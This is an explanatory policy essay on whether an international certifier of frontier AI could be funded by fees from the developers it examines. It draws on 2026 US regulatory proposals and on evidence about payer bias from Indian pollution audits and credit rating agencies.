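# Could an international certifier of frontier AI be funded by fees from the developers it certifies?

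## What an international AI certifier would do and where its money could come from

An international AI certifier would decide whether an AI model, the company behind it, or the country that oversees the company meets an agreed safety standard. None exists as of December 2026. Researchers have drawn up designs for one, and some governments have called for something like it, but according to *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), such proposals often neglect who would pay. One possible source is frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they are rich and theirs are the models that worry people. Whether their money could reach a certifier depends on what the certifier examines, because in at least one prominent design most developers would never deal with it.

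Frontier AI has no settled definition. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines it as general-purpose models, trained on broad data, whose capabilities are great enough to put public safety at risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, defines it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The two definitions cover much the same models now, but if dangerous capabilities get cheaper to build, the first definition will cover more and more companies while the second will still cover only the few at the front. The choice matters a good deal to a certifier funded by fees, because it affects how many developers would pay them. For now the list is short. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google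 DeepMind clearly in the lead, and also names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

Certification is a formal finding by an outside party that the person or organization examined meets a published standard. Trager and colleagues cite a comparison made by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Blix remarked that a sign saying an elevator had been inspected by the building's owner might not be as credible as one from an independent inspector. His comparison doesn't cover who pays the inspector, but it is usually the owner.

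A certificate also differs from a licence, which is a legal permission, because it has force only when others base decisions on it. Customers may pay more for wood with the Forest Stewardship Council's label, and governments can turn away airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. A frontier developer would have little reason to pay for a certificate that no customer or government asked to see.

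### What the certifier might examine

A certifier could approve training runs or releases, audit developers, or audit the national regulators that oversee developers. It could do several of these at once, but each requires different staff and access and would put the certifier in contact with different people.

Approving a training run means reviewing a model before it exists. In the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch for national regulators, a developer would file its plans in advance, including the training procedure, data and hardware. Either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would have technical means to check that the run used the declared hardware. Only runs above a computation threshold would need a licence. Trager and colleagues offered 10^24 arithmetic operations as an example in 2023 and expected regulators to adjust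 the figure as algorithms improved.

Examiners need the finished model to approve a release. They test what it can do, such as whether it can help someone break into computer systems, and decide whether the developer may offer it to customers. Delay hurts the developer most at this stage because it has already paid for training and is waiting to earn the money back.

An audit of a developer covers the company's conduct more than any one model. Trager and colleagues propose that regulators license AI companies based on the security of their systems, their compliance record and how they share their models. Regulators would also license operators of large data centres (for example, those with more than 1,000 specialised chips), who would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers and report customers training frontier models.

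Auditors assessing a national regulator would read the country's statutes and judge whether its agency has the powers and skill to enforce them. They might never examine an AI model.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues build their international proposal on this last kind of audit, which they call jurisdictional certification. It works roughly as follows.

1. Countries with advanced AI industries regulate at home, through licences and liability law, and help other countries set up similar agencies.
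2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO). With national regulators, it develops minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and the countries that oversee them.
3. The IAIO audits each country. It checks that the country has written the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. The audit would probably look at results as well as rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it scores countries on 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.
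4. Countries that pass receive a certificate. Participating states bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.
5. Optionally, the IAIO makes these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country has to enforce them against others in order to keep its own certificate.

The optional condition is meant to overcome states' long-standing reluctance to punish rule-breakers. Punishment also burdens the state that imposes it, so each state would rather leave it to another. If every certified country has the restrictions in its own law, they apply by default, and waiving them takes political effort. Trager and colleagues concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch. They also think the departure of a few large markets, or even one, could set off a cascade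 that weakened the whole agreement.

Civil aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits each state's oversight of its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

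The main reason to certify countries rather than the companies that build the models is secrecy. An inspector who sees enough of a frontier system to judge its safety may also see algorithms and training methods that rival states want. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under their design, each government inspects its own companies, and the international body inspects the government. They also expect a domestic regulator to act faster than the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA refers violations.

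The IAIO's customers are governments. It provides no direct service to frontier developers, so it has nothing to bill them for. Developers might still pay indirectly if national regulators charged the companies they license and governments paid the IAIO out of those fees or out of taxes. This is an inference from the design, not a funding plan by Trager and colleagues. Indirect payment would give the certifier some protection from an angry company, but the certifier would depend on money from the governments it audits, each of which wants to pass. That conflict of interest may be no milder than one created by charging companies directly.

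The IAIO could charge for one service that involves particular companies. Trager and colleagues would let it monitor companies at the request of the country where they are based, which would still impose any penalties. But they intend the service mainly for countries that cannot afford a capable agency of their own, and they expect the states that house the most advanced companies to run their own oversight. The IAIO would therefore sell inspections mostly in countries without frontier developers.

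A body that examined models directly could charge far more easily. The developer would submit a model, and the certifier could bill it for the weeks its staff spent on the examination. But the US and Chinese governments would each have to let international staff look closely at their leading companies' systems. Both have strong reasons to refuse, and jurisdictional certification is meant to avoid such access. People who favour direct examination often point to the IAEA, but Trager and colleagues doubt that its inspections would carry over to AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, those inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the leading powers.

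Trager and colleagues mention an intermediate option, in which states make access to trade conditional on direct monitoring of companies by the IAIO or a leading state. An American or Chinese developer might then need the IAIO's monitoring and could reasonably expect to pay for it. Trager and colleagues warn that this arrangement would amount to applying one country's laws inside another and would likely be controversial.

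### How international organisations pay for themselves

Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and sorted their income into three kinds.

Assessed contributions are compulsory payments by member governments under an agreed scale. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, sets each member's share by the tonnage of its merchant fleet, so the countries that benefit most pay the most. This money is dependable once members have agreed to it, but governments dislike recurring bills they do not control.

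Voluntary contributions are whatever governments or other donors choose to give. They supplied over 75 percent of the World Health Organization's annual budget when Curl wrote, and donors could withdraw them at any time. Curl reports that some observers suspected the organisation was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's money.

Fees are payments for a particular act. For example, the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, charges for processing radio filings. These charges, publication sales and other cost recovery together made up 20.9 percent of its 2024 budget. Curl treats fees as a kind of self-funding activity and finds that income from such activities rarely covers all of an organisation's costs.

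A developer's money could reach the certifier by any of these routes. It could pass through a national treasury as part of an assessed contribution. It could also come as a gift, which is the worst option for a certifier because the developer could stop giving after an unwelcome finding. Curl argues that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost all its voluntary contributions, because any decision that seems to favour the United States or China will probably upset the other.

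The developer could also pay a fee. Curl suggests that an organisation enforcing AI standards might charge for audits. He roughly estimates that this would raise $10 million a year from about 45 companies, a fraction of what he expects such an organisation to cost. His estimate assumes that member states pass laws requiring the leading companies to submit to the audits. Another option is a levy, which every covered developer would have to pay periodically whether or not it had a model under review. This would also need national laws, even if developers paid the certifier directly, because an international organisation has no general power to tax companies.

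### Where things stand in late 2026

A new intergovernmental AI body exists, but it is not a certifier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the organization's aims as international cooperation and global governance and reported no power to certify models, companies or countries. On 17 July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A fee-funded certifier would itself be paid for by a handful of companies in a handful of countries.

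Calls for stronger oversight came in the autumn, but none has yet produced a certifier. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs international inspections. In November Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

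In the United States, home to the leading developers, no federal statute requires a company to obtain approval before it releases a model. Oversight rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", a step that comes before public release. Under the order, these provisions may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

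The order does not charge developers for the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work. It also notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

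In practice, the system has been less voluntary than the order's text suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they were offline worldwide for 18 days. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for clearance to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration might avoid the word "licensing" because, according to a June analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, mandatory licensing would need statutory authority, the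 order invokes none, and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without that authority.

A more formal American regulator may follow. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised the prospect that industry and the administration would agree on a body like FINRA, which supervises American brokerages and is funded by them. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has also backed an industry-funded body. Bills before Congress, including the Frontier Act, had not become law by early December.

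The rules of the voluntary framework are secret. The White House finalised it in August without releasing it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does forbid sharing, and the ban extends to international bodies, an American developer that has joined the framework could not give an international certifier a model to examine, even if it were willing to pay.

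## Who wants developers to pay, and who objects

American politicians and AI executives argued for much of 2026 over who should check frontier models and, less often, who should pay for it. Almost all of their proposals are for a national body, but they are relevant to an international certifier, partly because several backers hope an American body would serve as an example for the rest of the world.

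### An industry-funded standards body

The best-known call for developers to pay comes from Hassabis, who heads one of them. In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, with funding that would "likely mostly come from industry". His reason is that the body would have to compete with developers for staff and would need enough computing power to test large models at scale. Public salaries are far below what developers offer, and legislatures usually budget by the year, while he wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter. Both facts help his case, though he doesn't claim that only industry could pay.

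The body would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored high enough would count as a "Frontier Lab". These labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

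Developers would have a lot of influence early on, because they would supply the money and the models, and the body would consult them on the tests. Hassabis wants the body to build its own tests later and keep them from the labs, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. As another safeguard, he described a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. He hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

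His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerages. Its fees include a share of each firm's revenue, an amount for each registered employee and a small charge on the securities the firm sells. FINRA proposes these fees but has to file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, which can suspend a fee it considers unfair. The SEC also reviews FINRA's other rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. A brokerage can't avoid the fees by leaving, because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to belong.

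On FINRA's board, "public" governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from the industry. The rule stems from a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the dealers who had most influence over it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA asked the SEC in November to allow an industry majority. If the SEC agrees, FINRA, which is Hassabis's model, will no longer have the independent majority he wants for AI.

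Critics doubt that the arrangement works well even now. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, though at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it isn't neutral, but it worked from public records that others can check.

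An AI body would also have only a handful of member firms, so offending one would be riskier than it is for FINRA, which has more than 3,000.

Hassabis's rivals liked the plan anyway. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic, but wanted a clear timetable for making it mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

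The Trump administration considered its own version. A Bloomberg report, carried in July by the insurance trade publication Claims Journal, described a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and the AI industry would have a larger role in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. It was still unclear how the regulator would be funded.

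The plan seems to have stalled. In mid-September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Gadinis, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). On 25 September he ruled out Bessent as his AI czar and said he would create an AI force (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). By early December there was no FINRA for AI, and the White House was instead working through a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and a voluntary accord with six companies.

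### Verifiers that developers hire

Under the accord, developers hire their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Members of Congress have worked on a stricter version of the same idea. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).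 In July, the two turned its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

Supporters see this as a way to get independent scrutiny of the few companies that matter without burdening the rest. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would also not have to build a large testing agency. Private verifiers would compete, hire specialists at market rates and update their methods, and officials would only have to supervise them.

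The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have developers pay for two kinds of examination. Both apply only to companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months |
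| Question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's other safeguards good enough? |
| Examiner | A competent third party | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Rule on pay | Payment may not depend on the result | None in the section on verifiers; the department must write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding |

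The rule on pay is weaker for verifiers than for auditors, although verifiers do the more important examination. An auditor checks whether a company keeps its own promises, while a verifier judges whether those promises are adequate. The Commerce Department could fill the gap by regulation. Even then, the developer would choose its verifier, and fear of losing the client could sway the verifier even without a bonus for a favorable finding. The top tier has so few companies that one client could be most of a verifier's business.

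But the bill also discourages leniency. A verifier has to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The department can order an extra assessment to check the findings. It must also revoke the verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, though it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from liability for catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms might want to be verifiers.

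The sponsors evidently expected problems with the verifiers' independence. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would count the licensed verifiers, assess whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence from the AI industry. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that the GAO would recommend ways to preserve that independence. The GAO could publicly criticise a verifier that had come under the industry's influence, but couldn't remove it.

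Developers would also owe the government a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The bill creates no fee for the much harder work of licensing and supervising verifiers, so taxpayers would presumably pay for it.

The July bill has since been revised. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new version of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal backer. It still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

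### A public regulator

People who want government evaluators tend to start with who should have the power to block a model's release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an AI counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, this federal agency could block releases from its first day. Amodei's position is strongest against the voluntary reviews that Hassabis's body would begin with, because a reviewer who can only advise is not much use if a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

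The FAA is funded mostly by taxes on air travel and general government funds, while Britain's Civil Aviation Authority gets nearly all of its money from charges on the industry. The aviation comparison therefore doesn't settle who should pay. Both agencies can ground an aircraft, so a public regulator can charge developers, as New York has chosen to do for frontier AI through a levy. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has been less demanding than he has. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

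Advocacy groups have also called for public authority. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that technology companies had repeatedly broken public trust and that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose. They also wanted mandatory, independent audits, and their demands do not rule out charging developers for them.

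Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, objects to self-regulation itself. In September he argued from past financial crises that self-regulatory bodies cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history gives this view some support. Its predecessor, the dealers' association, reformed in 1996 because the SEC had the staff to investigate it and the power to make it change. An AI standards body with a weak supervisor, or none, could go wrong in the same way for much longer. But this history supports putting a public agency above an industry-funded body, and Hassabis also wants federal oversight. The two sides disagree more about how much of the work the public agency should do itself.

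Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, strongly objects to public control. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so a president could fire the head of an AI regulator at will. Such a regulator might be independent of developers and still clear a model because the president wanted it cleared. Gadinis would prefer that an independent board write a standard and outside auditors check each lab against it.

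### Evaluators that take no money from developers

Some evaluators refuse payment from developers so that they have no income to lose by reporting bad news. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, relied mainly on donations through 2025 and took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It did accept free access to models and free computing credits, which are valuable to a small organisation.

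Gadinis reports that four developers gave METR a month's access to unreleased models in the spring of 2026. He also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal way around its safeguards, and published the result. These cases are useful evidence that evaluators can acquire technical skill without industry money. They are weaker evidence about certification, because neither organisation had to examine every frontier model to a deadline or decide whether it could go on sale.

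A developer can still pressure an evaluator that refuses its money by denying it access next time. The FRONTIER Act would address this by giving verifiers a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need. This right of access would work well with METR's funding model, if donors or governments could cover the cost.

### What changes when the body is international

Altman's proposal comes closest to an international certifier. Axios describes it as an "IAEA for AI", a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that wanted access to frontier models and markets would have to comply. The other proposals would need more adaptation, which would change their strengths and weaknesses.

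Hassabis's argument about capacity is stronger for an international certifier than for a US one. In the US, it shows that good examiners are expensive, but not that developers have to pay for them, because the government could easily afford a testing agency if Congress wanted one. An international body would have to persuade several legislatures to pay foreign officials to inspect their countries' most prized companies. Money from developers might be easier to get if national laws required them to pay.

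His argument about independence is weaker at the international level. FINRA can be funded by its members' fees and keep some credibility because the SEC reviews those fees, inspects its work and can discipline it. No international body does the SEC's job, so the founders of an industry-funded certifier would have to create a supervisor as well. Verifiers would face a similar difficulty. The Commerce Department can license a firm to examine OpenAI, but the Chinese government has no reason to trust that firm's opinion of OpenAI, and even less reason to let it examine Moonshot.

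Gadinis thinks accounting has already solved this problem. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. For decades the committee operated like a club, and the SEC wouldn't recognise its rules until that changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto, but only over who sat on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The precedent is encouraging, but the board only writes rules. It doesn't inspect companies or keep their products off the market, so a company has less to gain from pressuring it than a developer would from pressuring a certifier.

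Public authority is even harder to transfer to an international body. Amodei's regulator could block a release because a government backed it, but an international body would depend on its members for that power. Gadinis's worry would also be more serious there, since each of the two governments that matter most has its own developers to protect.

Axios found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want the United States to set the terms. Under Hassabis's plan, a Chinese developer that wanted to offer a frontier model to Americans would eventually have to submit it to a body that works with the US National Laboratories, which also design nuclear weapons, and might have to help pay for the tests. Kahn suggests that strict American standards could spread anyway, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement of new medicines. But he notes that a government building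 a model for its own military doesn't need American customers and would never have to submit it. Charging Chinese developers the same fees as American ones wouldn't get Beijing to join unless it also had a say in who runs the body and what the tests are.

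## Does being paid by the examined party change an examiner's findings?

Examiners tend to be more lenient with companies that pay them, but most of the evidence comes from markets where the company also chooses its examiner. Developers would have no alternative to a sole international certifier. How far the evidence applies to such a certifier therefore depends on whether examiners are lenient because the company pays them or because it can replace them.

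### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants in the state that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose a private audit firm and paid it directly. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

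As safeguards, the system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

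In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to test different rules in a sample of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to the new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
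3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect a check. About 44 percent of the colleges' readings exceeded the legal limit, but auditors reported violations in only about 16 percent of cases, leaving roughly two-thirds of violations unreported. Auditors also tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably to avoid attention. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

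The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such experiments, puts the fall at 28 percent.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's habits explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent where the excess was under half the limit. Honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that were likely to be punished. An honest certifier could likewise achieve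 little if its members ignored its findings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The new system therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

However, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so Duflo and colleagues tested them as a package. Even the second part changed both the payer and the price, since the fee nearly doubled. The researchers doubt that some parts would work alone. For instance, if a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would still get more work.

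Pay for accuracy is the only part of the new rules that the researchers could examine somewhat separately, because it started a year after the others. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus probably helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no random comparison group.

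The pool's money came from the research project rather than the plants, so it differed from anything a fee-funded certifier would use. Gujarat has since moved closer to having the examined companies pay. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, in 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and re-checks, and it introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed cost for the audit and that software assigns the auditor. The 80 percent figure comes from the two-year trial, so the permanent system may do better or worse.

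### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better grade usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies whose bonds they rate.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P, which followed in July 1974. To estimate the effect of payment, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why the difference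 disappeared.

The average effect was modest. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain from a generous rating.

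But a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the same two switches, agencies that charged issuers got better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. Companies that the issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also went on to earn higher profits. On this account, a company shares more confidential information with an agency it hires, which gives the agency good reasons for a higher rating.

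This is a serious alternative to the explanation that Jiang and colleagues give. It could account for the change in ratings of weaker companies, which may have had more to explain, but it explains the link to fees less well. Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency might learn more from a client and still give it the benefit of the doubt. In any case, the advantage comes from better information, which a certifier could get without being on the developer's payroll if national laws gave it access to the developer's models and staff.

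Default records help to show whether an agency rates a firm highly because it knows the firm well or because it favours the firm, since a well-informed high rating should go with fewer defaults. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, which covers India, reports that agencies rated issuers 0.3 notches higher if the issuers had also bought other services from them (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). Within each rating category, firms that had bought these services defaulted more often. Both effects grew with the amount the firms had paid.

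The issue became notorious in 2007 and 2008, when the rating agencies downgraded thousands of securities built from mortgages and other debts, some by as many as ten notches. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) examines ratings of such securities from 1999 to 2011, using 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency. It converts each deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors typically demanded at those ratings. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, this figure was lower by 41 percent of the sample average, indicating more favourable ratings. The difference was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

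Efing and Hau controlled for many measures of risk and for lasting differences between issuers. But issuers may have sent more business to the agencies whose methods happened to suit their deals. That would produce much the same pattern even if no agency was favouring any issuer.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, largely avoided this problem by looking at decisions agencies made after a borrower had signed its loan. They studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls below certain levels. Under a 2005 loan to Disney, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a downgrade to A- would have cost up to $225,000 a year. These contract terms should not affect an honest assessment of the borrower.

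Rating agencies seem to have been influenced by how much a downgrade would cost the borrower. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, they were 26 percent less likely to downgrade the borrower in a given quarter. They were especially reluctant to downgrade clients who could bring them more profit. To check whether borrowers facing a costly downgrade were just hiding bad news, Herpfer and Maturana looked at companies hurt by a collapse in commodity prices, which everyone could see, and still found the bias. The bias did not weaken after S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over their ratings before the financial crisis. Issuers paid for the ratings throughout, so the study can't show how the agencies would have behaved if investors had been paying.

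### Evidence that the payer matters little

*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the corporate bond ratings of three agencies that charge issuers with those of Egan-Jones, which charges investors, and found neither arrangement consistently better. S&P, though paid by issuers, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch, also paid by issuers, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and either about as accurate or less so.

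S&P and Fitch have the same source of income, but they did not differ from Egan-Jones in the same direction. This suggests that an agency's methods and competence can affect its ratings at least as much as who pays it. An independently funded certifier with mediocre staff could easily be worse than a skilled one funded by fees.

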